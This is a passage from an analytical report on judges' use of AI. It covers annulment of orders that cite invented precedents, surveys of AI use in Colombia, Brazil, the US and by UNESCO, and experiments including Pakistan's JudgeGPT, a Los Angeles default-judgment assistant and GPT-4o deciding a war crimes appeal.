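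Suppose the judge in the bail case reads the whole file, weighs every factor and grants bail, but a clerk carelessly adds one invented precedent on an undisputed point. Under the Indian rule the order is void, and the accused could return to custody.

Automatic annulment also gives the winning side a reason not to report invented cases. If the bank's lawyers had noticed in 2024 that six unfamiliar cases supported their client and had reported it, the client would have lost its order. They could have reported the problem at once and asked for a correction if an appeal court were able to replace the bad citations and uphold a sound result.

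Under the rule, a party that expects to lose could deliberately cite an invented case, hope that the judge copies it, and then have the judgment voided. A lawyer who did this would risk discipline, but a party without a lawyer has less to fear. The Court could prevent this by not letting a party benefit from a fake case that it introduced.

It is also difficult to decide what counts as fake. Tilhari quotes an English judgment of 2025 in which the solicitors' regulator listed 27 authorities that it said did not exist. The judge thought two of them were real cases, one cited with an extra letter in its name and the other attributed to the wrong court. People made such mistakes long before chatbots. The Indian ruling covers only invented material, but a losing party now has a strong incentive to present a typing error as an invention.

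Justice Tilhari's approach suits questions that an appeal court can answer for itself. Whether a court may leave objections to a commissioner's report until trial is a question of law, so he could answer it from genuine authorities without sending the case back to the court in Vijayawada. Cancelling the order would only have delayed a lawsuit that began in 2019.

His approach is less suitable when the first judge had discretion, as with bail or sentencing. Several outcomes may be lawful in such cases, so proving that the result was permissible does not show that a judge chose it for good reasons. Another judge should then decide the matter afresh, quickly and on the existing file, and anyone already released should stay free in the meantime. The Supreme Court's two-week target and its order to leave things as they stood lend some support to this. However, the Court sent the case back to the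 same tribunal without requiring different members to hear it, while the Fifth Circuit required a new judge.

#### Discipline

Punishing the person responsible would deter carelessness without penalizing the parties. So far, courts have mostly punished lawyers. The Indian judges called reliance on fake precedents a serious lapse by a judge and wrote that accountability must have consequences. But the only disciplinary step they ordered was for the Bar Council to set rules and penalties for lawyers, even though the fakes in that case had apparently come from the tribunal.

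The American cases followed a similar pattern. Lawyers who file invented citations can face fines and referral to their professional body, as Robinson points out, but the Fifth Circuit did not penalise Judge Wingate. Both judges said they had taken "appropriate action" over the junior person who used the AI. A system in which an intern answers for an opinion issued in a judge's name is hard to defend, particularly when people usually justify letting judges use AI by saying that judges remain responsible for the result.

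Severe discipline could also discourage judges from admitting mistakes. The Vijayawada judge told the High Court exactly what she had done, while the insolvency tribunal does not appear to have given a comparable account. If her honesty ends her career, the next judge will have a reason to blame someone else. Courts could respond with training when a judge promptly admits a first mistake, and save serious penalties for concealment or repetition.

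### Why these are the failures that get found

It is unusually easy to prove that a cited case was invented. Anyone with a law database can search for it without understanding the dispute or the law, and everyone will agree on the result. Invented cases also suggest that AI was involved, since judges rarely make up cases themselves.

A chatbot's bad argument is harder to notice, and harder to trace to AI, when the cases it cites are real. If the judge in the bail case grants bail after reading a chatbot's one-sided account of a genuine precedent, the prosecution may appeal and win, but the appeal court will record an ordinary error of law, because judges overlooked precedents long before AI. If the prosecution does not appeal, nobody will record the error.

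The Mississippi case contains both kinds of failure, an invented case (*Cousins*) and misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. The misreadings could have come from Perplexity, the law clerk or Judge Wingate, and the published accounts do not identify the source. If AI produced them, they affected the case more than one false citation did, and no list of hallucinations would include them.

Lists of incidents are a poor measure of how often AI decides cases because they leave out persuasive errors and invented cases that no losing party had the means to look up. Official statistics do not measure this either. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Congress that it knew only anecdotally of judges taking action over AI use in court filings and did not track such action nationally. Its interim guidance of July 2025 recommends verifying all AI output and warns against delegating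 decisions to AI, but leaves users to consider whether to disclose their use of AI.

The count of incidents may soon become more misleading. A research tool that retrieves cases from a proper database should invent fewer of them, and publishing offices can catch most of the rest automatically. Fake precedents could then almost disappear even as judges relied on AI reasoning more than before, so a drop in incidents would not prove that judges were overseeing AI more carefully.

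India's rule has the same gap. The July ruling voids an order that cites one fake case, even if the judge thought the matter through, but does not affect an order in which AI chose the outcome and wrote every paragraph, as long as the judge checked that each citation was genuine. Colombia's Constitutional Court did nearly the opposite in T-323, where it upheld the Cartagena ruling because of the judge's own reasons.

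Random audits would reveal more about these errors than waiting for complaints. A court could draw 200 recent orders, including some that nobody appealed, and have experienced lawyers compare each with its file. Checking the citations would produce the first real estimate of how common invented cases are. Reading the files would also show how often an order ignored an important document or a leading precedent, which no database search can reveal. The auditors could seldom tell whether AI had caused an omission unless the court also kept records of AI use.

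## Surveys of how judges use AI

A survey can reach judges who have never disclosed using AI and whose orders nobody has challenged. In July 2024, Colombia's Superior Council of the Judiciary sent a questionnaire to everyone who works in the country's courts. Of the 3,152 respondents, 29% had used AI in their work and about 92% thought the judiciary needed guidelines for using it. In *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary*, Gutiérrez and Peralta (2025) analysed the answers alongside two smaller surveys of their own.

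UNESCO (2024) reported on a survey of "judicial operators", who include prosecutors and lawyers as well as judges. Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) wrote to every serving judge and court employee in the country for its survey, *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro*. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) drew a random sample of 502 US federal judges. The researchers knew of nobody who had done this before, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026).

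| Survey | Who answered | When | What counted as use | Share who had used AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | 563 judges, court staff, prosecutors, lawyers and researchers in 96 countries | September 2023 to April 2024 | AI tools such as ChatGPT, for work | 44% |
| Brazil | 1,681 judges, or 9% of the total (16,844 staff also answered) | May and June 2024 | Generative AI for text, including private use | 49% of judges |
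| Colombia | 3,152 judges and staff, or just over 8% of the total | July 2024 | Any AI tool that makes the job easier or faster | 29% |
| United States | 112 federal judges, or 22% of those asked | December 2025 | Any of 12 named tools, however rarely, for judicial work | 62% |

These percentages can't be compared directly because the surveys' questions and respondents differed so much. Only the American figure is limited to judges and their judicial work.

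### What counts as use

The Colombian survey asked whether people used AI tools that made their work quicker or easier. A judge who tried ChatGPT once and found it useless could truthfully answer no, and a clerk who relied on a grammar checker could answer yes.

The 49% in Brazil includes judges who had used a chatbot only at home. About a third of the 49%, or a sixth of all the judges who answered, had used one professionally. Gutiérrez and Peralta report that half of the users in UNESCO's survey had used AI only once or about once a month, so roughly 22% of all respondents used it more often.

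Jaitley and colleagues asked judges how often they used each of the 12 tools "in your work as a judge", and 22.4% used at least one daily or weekly. A later question offered a list of tasks and the option "I don't use AI in my work". Fifteen judges chose that option after naming at least one tool they used, and three of these judges had reported weekly use. The share of judges who use AI is therefore 62% by the first question and 49% by the second.

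The researchers suggest that these 15 judges made a mistake or use AI too rarely to count it. Some may also not think of a feature inside a familiar legal database as AI, since the survey did not define the term. Westlaw's AI research tool was the most widely used of the 12, at 38%, followed by ChatGPT at 29%. Another judge mentioned looking at the answer from Gemini, Google's AI model, when it appears in an ordinary search.

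### Research, drafting and the outcome

The American survey distinguishes most clearly between tasks. These are some of the answers from the 110 judges who answered its question about tasks, which let them choose as many as they liked.

| Task | Judges who use AI for it |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 33 (30.0%) |
| Reviewing documents | 17 (15.5%) |
| Drafting letters, articles and other text not filed in cases | 8 (7.3%) |
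| Informing decisions | 5 (4.5%) |
| Editing orders, opinions and other case documents | 3 (2.7%) |
| Drafting orders, opinions and other case documents | 2 (1.8%) |
| Making decisions | 2 (1.8%) |

So at most seven judges used AI to inform or make decisions. Jaitley and colleagues also report that 12 judges (10.9%) used AI for "decision making", a broader category that includes preparing questions for a hearing. At least five of the 12 must have chosen only that task. Someone who saw only the broader figure might conclude that one federal judge in nine uses AI to help decide cases.

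Almost nothing is known about the two judges who said they "make decisions" with AI. The question did not specify which decisions, so they could have meant the outcome of a case or the order in which to hear motions. If the sample is representative, two in 110 corresponds to about 32 of the 1,738 federal judges in the population the researchers sampled, but with so few answers, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 110.

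The research figure may include more AI influence on outcomes than the decision figure does. If a judge asks a research tool whether a claim was filed too late, accepts its answer and dismisses the case, the tool may have settled the outcome, yet the judge could honestly tick only "conduct legal research". So could the Cartagena judge, who asked ChatGPT whether courts should grant claims like the one before him. Such survey answers apply the task test and share its weakness, because they show what the judge asked for but not how the judge used the tool's reply.

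In Colombia, too, people mostly reported using chatbots to find and handle information. The most common uses in the Council's survey were looking up general information (52%) and legal information (48%) and summarising or simplifying texts (48%), followed by proofreading and generating ideas. If these are percentages of the people who used AI, about 14% of all respondents had looked up legal information with a chatbot. In Brazil, about 15% of the judges who had used generative AI had used it to search for case law.

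Gutiérrez and Peralta surveyed court employees at the start and end of a 50-hour course on AI in early 2024, asking what they did with a chatbot's answers. Only 4% at the start and 1% at the end said they used the answers without checking or correcting them. Most of the others said they either checked and corrected the text or used it to understand the issue and then wrote their own.

This is reassuring if true, but few people who work in a court would admit to copying a chatbot's answer unchecked, especially at the end of a course that taught them not to. "Checked" could also mean anything from glancing at the text to reading every case it cited.

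### Training and rules

The surveys do not show whether the course led more participants to use generative AI at work. The share who had used it rose from 26% of 1,391 respondents in the first survey to 44% of 824 in the second, but both percentages represent about 360 people. The share could have risen without anyone starting to use AI if participants who lost interest in it were less likely to answer the second survey. The researchers could not check this because they could not match the two sets of answers, and they had no comparison group.

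Dropout cannot explain all of the change, because the number of people using any AI tool daily rose from about 70 to about 140 even though far fewer people answered. Some of these users might have increased their use anyway, as chatbots were spreading quickly at the time.

The course had less effect on what people used chatbots for. It stressed that chatbots are unreliable, yet both before and after the course, 59% of those who reported their uses searched for case law with one. Training may increase use of AI without steering people away from riskier tasks. Gutiérrez and Peralta conclude that courts also need technical measures and rules. More than 80% of the users in their surveys had free versions, which may share whatever a court employee types in. A court can block these versions on its own computers.

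Elsewhere, many respondents had no training. In UNESCO's survey, 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training on AI. Among the American judges, 39% recalled that the court administration had offered training, and about three-quarters of those attended. In Brazil, 52% of respondents said that not knowing how to use the tools properly was a limitation.

The American survey also covered the rules judges set for their own staff. A third of the judges permitted AI, 20% formally prohibited it, 18% discouraged it without formally banning it, and 24% had no official policy. These labels are a poor guide to the actual rules. One judge who "formally prohibited" AI let clerks use it for research in Westlaw. Another, who "permitted and encouraged" it, allowed staff only to summarise long materials with tools in Westlaw or its competitor Lexis. The researchers did not ask whether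 judges knew about the federal courts' interim national guidance of July 2025.

Colombia's 92% shows strong demand for guidelines but not which kind respondents wanted, because a judge who wanted clear permission to use ChatGPT and a judge who wanted to ban it would both have said yes.

### Reported use and disclosed cases

Judges have publicly disclosed AI use in only a handful of cases, but hundreds have reported it in surveys. About 280 Brazilian judges, a sixth of those who answered, said they had used generative AI professionally, and 920 people in Colombia's courts reported using AI at work. These are minimum numbers whether or not the respondents were typical, because people who didn't answer could only add to them. The disclosed cases are therefore a small fraction of actual use.

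The gap does not show that judges were hiding anything improper, because much of the reported use was for emails, talks and background reading, which few people would expect a judgment to mention. Many of the Colombian respondents were probably court staff who don't sign judgments, and Colombia introduced its duty to disclose five months after the survey.

The gap between the surveys and the disclosures also doesn't show how often AI decided a case. The surveys count people and the disclosures count cases, and one person may use AI in hundreds of cases or none. If 22% of all federal judges used AI once a week, they would use it about 20,000 times a year. Dividing the two faulty federal orders that came to light in July 2025 by that number would give an extremely low but unreliable error rate, because it would leave out every error nobody noticed. In both orders, a junior member of staff used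 the AI, whereas the estimate covers only use by judges.

Researchers could ask more specific questions about judges' last ten decisions: how many they used AI for, whether they read its output before forming a view, when they last rejected an output, and whether they told the parties. The answer about rejections would help show whether their review was meaningful. Judges would still be reporting on themselves, but they would find it harder to give vague or flattering answers about ten particular cases than about their general habits.

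### Who answers and what they admit

In each of the three national surveys, most recipients did not respond, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI or unusually worried about it. The CNJ argues that its results are free of this selection bias because respondents resembled the whole judiciary in age and gender, but two judges of the same age and gender can differ greatly in their interest in technology. In the CNJ survey, 64% of judges who also teach had used generative AI, compared with 47% of those who don't. If judges who teach were more willing to fill in a research questionnaire, the survey's figure for overall AI use would be too high.

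Random sampling only partly solves this problem. Jaitley and colleagues selected 502 judges at random, but the judges could decide whether to respond, and 390 did not. The reported margin of error of about nine percentage points accounts only for chance in selecting the judges. Sixty-nine judges reported using at least one of the tools. If none of the 390 who did not respond used AI, the true rate among the 502 would be 14%, and if all of them did, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but the data cannot rule out rates well outside the margin of error.

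Some judges who use AI will also not admit it in a survey. The American researchers promised confidentiality but collected email addresses, so a judge who had broken a rule had to trust them to keep that promise. Several respondents described the consequences of a mistake with AI. One would consider resigning over an opinion with hallucinated citations, and another considered citing invented cases grounds for dismissing a clerk.

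Judges also reported on their staff's use of AI, and 45% said nobody else in their chambers used it. The judge in the New Jersey case could have given the same answer in good faith and been wrong, because an intern used ChatGPT against chambers policy without telling anyone. One respondent said that a clerk had finished a legal memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write its own version, which cited 11 cases, ten of them fake.

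Researchers can ask about forbidden behaviour without exposing anyone by having each judge privately toss a coin, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and tell the truth if it lands tails. If 550 of 1,000 judges say yes, about 500 of those answers come from the coin. The other 50 come from the roughly 500 judges who got tails, so roughly 10% of judges probably broke the rule. Nobody can tell whether a particular judge's "yes" came from the coin. The coin adds so much noise that the method needs a large sample, so it would work better in Brazil than with 112 American judges.

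### Old figures in new reports

People still quote UNESCO's 44% figure, from late 2023, as if it were current. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) states that 44% of judicial operators "already use AI tools in their work", without saying when they were surveyed. DCAF's *Artificial intelligence and access to justice in fragile and conflict-affected situations* (2026) gives the date but describes the 44% as "actively using ChatGPT". Half of them had used AI tools only once or about monthly, and ChatGPT was only an example UNESCO gave of such a tool. The sample also averaged fewer than six people per country, so it was a poor measure of how judges in any one country worked.

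Even the American figures, from December 2025, are now a year old. Some of the judges were waiting for their courts to approve AI tools and planned to use them once they had access and training. Judges' use of AI could have increased sharply since then even if their attitudes haven't changed.

A repeat of Colombia's survey would be hard to interpret because the rules have since changed. In July 2024, the country had no specific rule on court staff's use of chatbots. Since December 2024, staff have had a duty to avoid the free versions that most users in the course surveys relied on. If fewer people now reported using AI, the Council could not tell whether use had fallen or people had become less willing to admit it.

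## Experiments with judges and language models

Experiments can record what people do with AI instead of relying on what they report. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, ran the largest such trial, which tested a chatbot built for judges in Pakistan. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested a tool designed with the Los Angeles Superior Court. *Judge AI* tested a language model without a human, giving it the file from an earlier experiment with judges.

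| Experiment | AI model | Who decided | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT in Pakistan | OpenAI's GPT-4 family | 1,559 trial judges in their daily work | Courts with more and fewer judges who had the tool |
| Default judgments | GPT-4.1 | 66 law students, using real court files | Students with and without AI |
| Judge AI | GPT-4o, with reruns on newer models | The model, using an edited file from a real case | The model against 31 judges and 91 students |

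All these models are older than the best ones now available, so the accuracy figures are probably out of date. The findings on how people respond to AI advice may remain valid longer.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. The researchers built JudgeGPT with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains the country's judges. About half of all trial judges, from 118 districts, volunteered for the experiment.

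JudgeGPT is a chatbot that searches 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes before answering. The search returns the ten passages that best match its keywords, and the model uses them to write an answer. Footnotes link to the passages so that the judge can check them. Instructions that users don't see tell the model to cite only cases it has been given, which should make invented precedents rarer. The keyword search can still miss the leading case if that case uses different words. The published instructions don't tell the model to refuse if a judge asks who should win.

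The researchers assigned the judges at random to three groups:

- 1,197 received JudgeGPT and a course on how to use it
- 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law
- 182 took the general course without receiving JudgeGPT.

The groups are unequal because the Academy wanted more judges to have the tool and the tailored course. Each course had six lectures, home assignments and a final project. In the tailored course, judges practised research, summarising and drafting, and were repeatedly told to check the output against its sources.

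Tailored training increased use. Forty weeks after getting access, judges who took the tailored course had sent an average of more than 200 prompts each, compared with fewer than 50 for those who took the general course.

In the follow-up survey, 55% of judges in the third group said they also used AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week, so the trial compares JudgeGPT with whatever chatbots judges had found for themselves.

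#### Where the 6.3% comes from

The best-known result is that a district with a typical share of trained judges resolved 1,848 more cases a year, 6.3% above the average. The estimate uses totals that Pakistan publishes by district, and the latest figures end in December 2024. The 182 judges without JudgeGPT didn't start their course until February 2025, so the estimate can't be used to compare judges with the tool to judges without it.

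Mehmood and colleagues used the first wave of the trial instead, 487 judges who received JudgeGPT and the tailored course in March 2024. They calculated what share of each district's judges belonged to this wave. They then tested whether districts with a higher share increased their output more in 2024 than other districts did, a method called difference-in-differences. In simplified form, the equation is:

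*cases resolved = district's usual level + national change that year + β × share of first-wave judges (in 2024 only)*

The researchers also adjusted for the number of judges and vacancies. They estimated β at 9,239 cases. In the median district, a fifth of judges were in the first wave, and a fifth of 9,239 is 1,848.

The method assumes that all the districts would have changed in the same way without JudgeGPT. Random assignment only partly guarantees this. According to *Courts of Tomorrow Experimental Design* (2024), 979 judges registered at first, and the researchers randomly chose 487 of them to get the tool first. But the number of volunteers in each district was not random, and a district with many volunteers might also have had an energetic chief judge who was already clearing the backlog. The districts looked similar before the trial, which helps, but adjusting for the number of volunteers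 would have been a better safeguard. The remaining 492 volunteers were due to get the tool in September 2024, so the results for the last months of that year also include their use of it.

It is also hard to see how the judges could have saved enough time to produce this effect when they used AI so little. If a fifth of the judges caused a 6.3% rise and their colleagues worked as before, each of them must have resolved about 32% more cases. They were sending about five prompts a week, while the average judge in the trial reported deciding more than 25 cases a week.

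The data give further reasons for caution. Pakistan's courts closed 1.8 million cases in 2022, 3.3 million in 2023 and 5 million in 2024, so uneven growth across districts could easily produce a difference of 6.3%. The paper's summary statistics also list the average share of first-wave judges as 1.68 and the maximum as 48, although a share can't exceed 1. This may be a mistake only in the table, but if the same numbers went into the estimate, a few districts could account for most of the result. The estimate stayed positive when the researchers left out each region in turn, but the 6.3% is much less certain than one would expect from a trial with 1,559 judges.

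#### How the researchers measured quality

The first measure of quality was the number of appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, which fell by less than 1% in districts with more trained judges. These were appeals to another judge within the same court, because review by a higher court can take years. A low appeal rate suggests there were few obvious mistakes, but it is weaker evidence that there were few persuasive ones, since a litigant may be less likely to challenge a wrong decision that reads well.

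The second measure used about 4,000 opinions that judges submitted as coursework. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, compared opinions that the same judge had written before and after the course, without labels showing which came first. It rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and tailored training, and in 42% for judges without the tool. The estimate is imprecise, and the difference could be due to chance. Two Pakistani lawyers who assessed 90 pairs agreed with the model 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time.

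Judges knew their instructors would receive these opinions, so they may have submitted their better ones. The comparison also favors clarity and good written reasoning, which a chatbot can add without making the outcome more correct.

#### What judges asked JudgeGPT to do

The chat logs are the most valuable part of the trial because they record what judges typed. A classifier sorted the conversations of 805 judges by task.

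| What the judge asked for | Average share of a judge's conversations |
|---|---|
| An answer to a general legal question | 40% |
| Improvements to text already written | 17% |
| New text, such as a draft order | 15% |
| Relevant statutes or cases | 12% |
| How to rule in a specific case | 8% |
| A summary of a document, or an answer from it | 4% |

Mehmood and colleagues also classified the conversations by how much of the work the judge handed over. In 18% of them, the judge asked JudgeGPT to decide the outcome, produce the reasoning or draft the opinion, with little guidance beyond the facts. One judge asked whether a man accused of smuggling was entitled to bail. Another described two brothers' dispute over a family business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" Colombia's Constitutional Court would not allow a judge to put either question to an AI.

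At least half of the 805 judges asked JudgeGPT how to rule in a specific case at least once. By contrast, at most seven of 110 American federal judges said in a survey that they used AI to inform or make decisions. Some of the Pakistani prompts may have been coursework, since the assignments required judges to use the tool, and the classifier may have mislabeled others. Even so, judging from the logs, surveys seem to miss much of this use.

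Tailored training changed how judges used JudgeGPT. Compared with judges who had JudgeGPT but took the general course, judges who took the tailored course used it more to improve text and summarise documents, and less for general legal questions, where their course had warned of hallucinations. They also gave it more tasks where they had already made the decision and only wanted help carrying it out. This is better evidence that training works than the Colombian surveys, because the researchers assigned the courses at random.

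The course treated summarising as a low-risk task, although a judge can't easily notice what a summary leaves out. Training may also have increased the total number of decisions that judges handed over. If a fifth of prompts hand over a decision, a trained judge who writes 200 prompts hands over 40 decisions, while an untrained judge who writes 50 hands over ten. Training would have to cut the proportion by three-quarters to bring the trained judge's number down to ten.

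#### Could the trial detect an AI decision?

The trial's main results measure how many cases courts resolved, how often people appealed and how well the opinions read. They can't show whether judges handed over some of their judgment to the model. If using JudgeGPT had led judges to refuse bail to 100 people they would otherwise have released, these measures might all have stayed the same.

Comparing bail rates between the groups would help but could miss the tool's effect. If the tool turned 50 grants into refusals and 50 refusals into grants, it would have determined the outcome of 100 cases without changing the overall rate.

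The researchers tested the opinions for biased language about women and religion and found no clear effect. This makes that kind of harm less likely, but a judge can follow a chatbot's advice without writing anything biased.

The logs could support a better test. Researchers could take the conversations in which a judge asked how to rule, find the final orders and count how often the judge followed the answer. That count wouldn't show what the judge would have done alone, so they could also delay JudgeGPT's answer in a random half of such conversations until the judge had typed a provisional view. If judges who answered first disagreed with the model more often, its advice was probably influencing the others.

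### Default judgments in Los Angeles

When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can rule for the other side without a trial, which is called a default judgment. In debt collection cases at the Los Angeles Superior Court, only 6% of defendants respond. The losing side found the invented precedents in the cases described earlier, but in these cases it is usually absent, so court staff have to catch any errors themselves.

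The court's attorneys manually review up to 30,000 of these requests a year. They spend an average of four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in a file of about 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and collect them. They found that:

- 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether, such as a claim made too late
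- 10% should have led to a smaller award
- 32% needed corrections before judgment.

The audit included 92 cases chosen at random from all requests. The court had granted all 92, although six had defects serious enough for refusal. Human review without AI was a weak safeguard here, partly because the reviewers had very little time.

#### How the tool presents its advice

The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build a tool called the Default Assistant. It examines each legal requirement in four steps:

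1. It converts the file to text and finds the four or ten pages that seem most relevant.
2. GPT-4.1 picks out quotations and tables that bear on the requirement.
3. The software looks for each one in the original file and discards any it can't find.
4. GPT-4.1 recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation and links to the evidence.

The reviewer can click a link to see the original page, usually with the passage highlighted, before recording their own answer. This choice draws on earlier research, summarised by Worledge and colleagues, in which people tended to trust an AI's wrong answers more when it explained its reasoning in ordinary prose, while evidence they can check may have the opposite effect. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students, in which AI highlighting cut reading time by 30% without a measured loss of quality.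 AI summaries alone neither saved time nor improved the work.

The third step should stop invented quotations from reaching the reviewer, but it can't recover a page that the first step missed. The links help least when a document is absent from the file, because there is nothing to link to and the reviewer has to search for it.

#### Accuracy and time

The 66 participants were law students who trained for 80 minutes with materials designed by the researchers and a court attorney. The researchers randomly assigned students to work with or without the tool, and each group produced half of the reviews. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Trained research assistants had already established the correct answers.

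| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and a claim made in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
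| Request that matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

On average, the tool raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by 26%, from about 49 seconds to 37. The gains were largest for facts that students otherwise had to search for across several pages.

Students with AI were only about one percentage point more accurate than the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI improved the students' work, but much weaker evidence that having a student involved gave better results than using the AI alone.

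Much of the gain came from rejecting fewer valid cases. Students with the tool rejected nine of the 11 cases with the most serious defects, and students without it rejected eight. But the tool halved the share of valid cases that students rejected on these grounds, from 18% to 9%, which mainly helps the companies suing. Debtors benefited most clearly when a company asked for more than it had claimed in its complaint. Students with the tool caught 17 of these 18 cases, and students without it caught 11. Results in court could differ, since the court's own staff rejected far fewer cases than the students did.

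#### When the AI was wrong

About 7% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. Students caught most of these mistakes, but for each requirement they accepted bad advice in a few cases that a student without AI got right. The group with AI found 12 of 19 defects involving debtors' addresses, and the group without it found 13. A difference of one case means little, but the tool didn't help students find that kind of defect.

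The accuracy figures also imply that students overruled the AI dozens of times when it was right. These errors are evidence that the students formed their own views. They had the conditions for meaningful review, with links to the evidence, ten minutes per case and no penalty for disagreeing.

Court staff would have less time and would use the tool for much longer. Someone who has seen 300 correct recommendations in a row may stop opening the links, and an experiment lasting a few hours can't measure that. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court, which could track how often staff open the evidence and reject the advice over time.

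### A model decides a war crimes appeal

Each requirement in the Los Angeles study had a correct answer in the file. Many judicial decisions have no such answer, and *Judge AI*, by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, tested a model on one of them. It reused an experiment that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had based on a real appeal at the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

In 2016, Spamann and Klöhn reported how 31 US federal judges decided an appeal after the researchers had changed two parts of the file. The trial court had convicted a senior general of aiding and abetting atrocities committed by an army he had supplied. The question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

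The first change was to the defendant's character. Some judges read about a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. Others read about an unrepentant Serb who mocked the tribunal. This should have made no difference to the legal question. The second change was to the precedent. One earlier decision supported the conviction by holding that specific direction was unnecessary. The other required specific direction, which supported reversal. Neither was strictly binding, but a judge would normally give either some weight.

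Spamann and Klöhn later gave the same task to 91 students. Posner and Saran then had GPT-4o decide each of the four versions 25 times. The table gives the approximate share of decisions that upheld the conviction.

| Version of the case | Federal judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic defendant, precedent supports conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic defendant, precedent supports conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
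| Sympathetic defendant, precedent supports reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic defendant, precedent supports reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

When precedent supported the conviction, the judges' decisions depended heavily on the defendant's character, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. GPT-4o was also more likely to uphold a conviction when precedent supported it, which was not true of the judges as a group. But it upheld about three-quarters of convictions even when precedent went against them, so it followed precedent less closely than the students did. Posner and Saran suggest that it may favour upholding convictions because real appeal courts usually do.

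The judges' percentages are imprecise because only 31 people were spread across four versions. For example, the judges upheld the sympathetic man's conviction much more often when precedent favored him, which is odd. Posner and Saran found a similar contrast in a second experiment, about which state's law should govern damages after a car accident. The 61 judges responded to neither the law nor sympathy, while the models mostly followed the law.

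#### What the written reasons left out

Sympathy seems to have influenced the judges, but none of them mentioned it in their reasons. Written reasons were therefore incomplete evidence of a judge's thinking even before chatbots could write them.

GPT-4o's reasons were no better a guide to how it decided. Posner and Saran told it to decide as a legal realist, meaning a judge who considers the practical and moral effects of a ruling as well as the rules. It still upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction every time, but now justified this by citing the realities of modern warfare.

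#### Does following the law make it a better judge?

*Judge AI* reports that many readers concluded GPT-4o was the better judge. They argued that two men who gave the same help to the same kind of army should get the same answer on whether it was a crime. One man's good behavior after the war is irrelevant to that question, in their view, so a model that ignores it treats the two men equally.

Posner and Saran disagree, mainly because GPT-4o decided much as the students did. They argue that if GPT-4o was better than the judges, the students were too, and few people would want students to replace judges. They also think a judge's willingness to depart from a rule can be a strength, because rules sometimes produce results that nobody intended or would accept.

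The comparison with students is not very convincing. Students could be better than judges at ignoring an irrelevant fact in a written exercise and much worse at running a trial or questioning a witness. The argument about flexibility is stronger, but this experiment doesn't test it well. The judges were apparently responding to a man's character, and none of them defended doing so. They weren't correcting a rule that had produced an absurd result.

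Whether GPT-4o's approach is better also depends on the type of case. Character was legally irrelevant in the war crimes appeal, but a judge deciding a bail application is legally required to consider the person's character and standing, so a model that ignored them would be making a mistake. The experiment is evidence that GPT-4o was less easily distracted than these judges on one question of law, but not that a model would use discretion well.

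#### Unstable answers

Repeating the experiment with the same settings changed 24 of GPT-4o's 100 decisions. A judge who consulted it twice about the same appeal might have received opposite answers, each with fluent reasons. The balance between the four versions barely changed, so averages can make a model look more stable than its individual decisions are.

GPT-4o's answers also depended on the wording of the question. When Posner and Saran asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar rather than as a judge, it followed precedent more closely, but the defendant's character now affected its answers.

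Another 14 tests used different models or settings. In 12 of them, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Both exceptions came from GPT-4.1, the model behind the Default Assistant. At one setting, it tended to do the opposite of what precedent suggested. A model that is good at finding a payment date in a file may still be unreliable on a disputed point of law.

Some models that could read the whole file did respond to how sympathetic the defendant was. GPT-4o had worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent because the judgment didn't fit into its memory. Posner and Saran suspect that the summaries left out subtle signs of the defendant's character, an omission that may have helped here because those details were irrelevant.

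### Does an AI draft anchor the judge?

None of the three experiments tested whether a complete AI draft makes a judge more likely to reach its conclusion. The Los Angeles study comes closest, because the students saw a recommendation before answering and sometimes accepted a wrong one. But they were checking facts against a file, while a judge reading a draft bail order has fewer ways to prove it wrong. The Chinese studies don't settle the question either, because the Shanghai fieldwork concerned sentencing recommendations and Liu and Li's experiment with judges gave mixed results.

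A direct test would give judges the same bail file, chosen so that either outcome was reasonable. A third of them would get no draft, a third would get an AI draft granting bail, and a third would get an equally good AI draft refusing it. Suppose 65% of judges who got the draft granting bail granted it, compared with 40% of those who got the draft refusing it. Which draft they got would then have changed the outcome for about a quarter of the judges, or more if a draft ever led a judge to do the opposite of what it proposed. An appeal court reading any one of the orders would probably see nothing wrong.

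An experiment would need about 60 judges per group to detect a difference of that size reliably. This is far more than the 31 judges in the war crimes study, but a small fraction of the number who volunteered in Pakistan. Using closed or invented cases would avoid putting anyone's liberty at risk.

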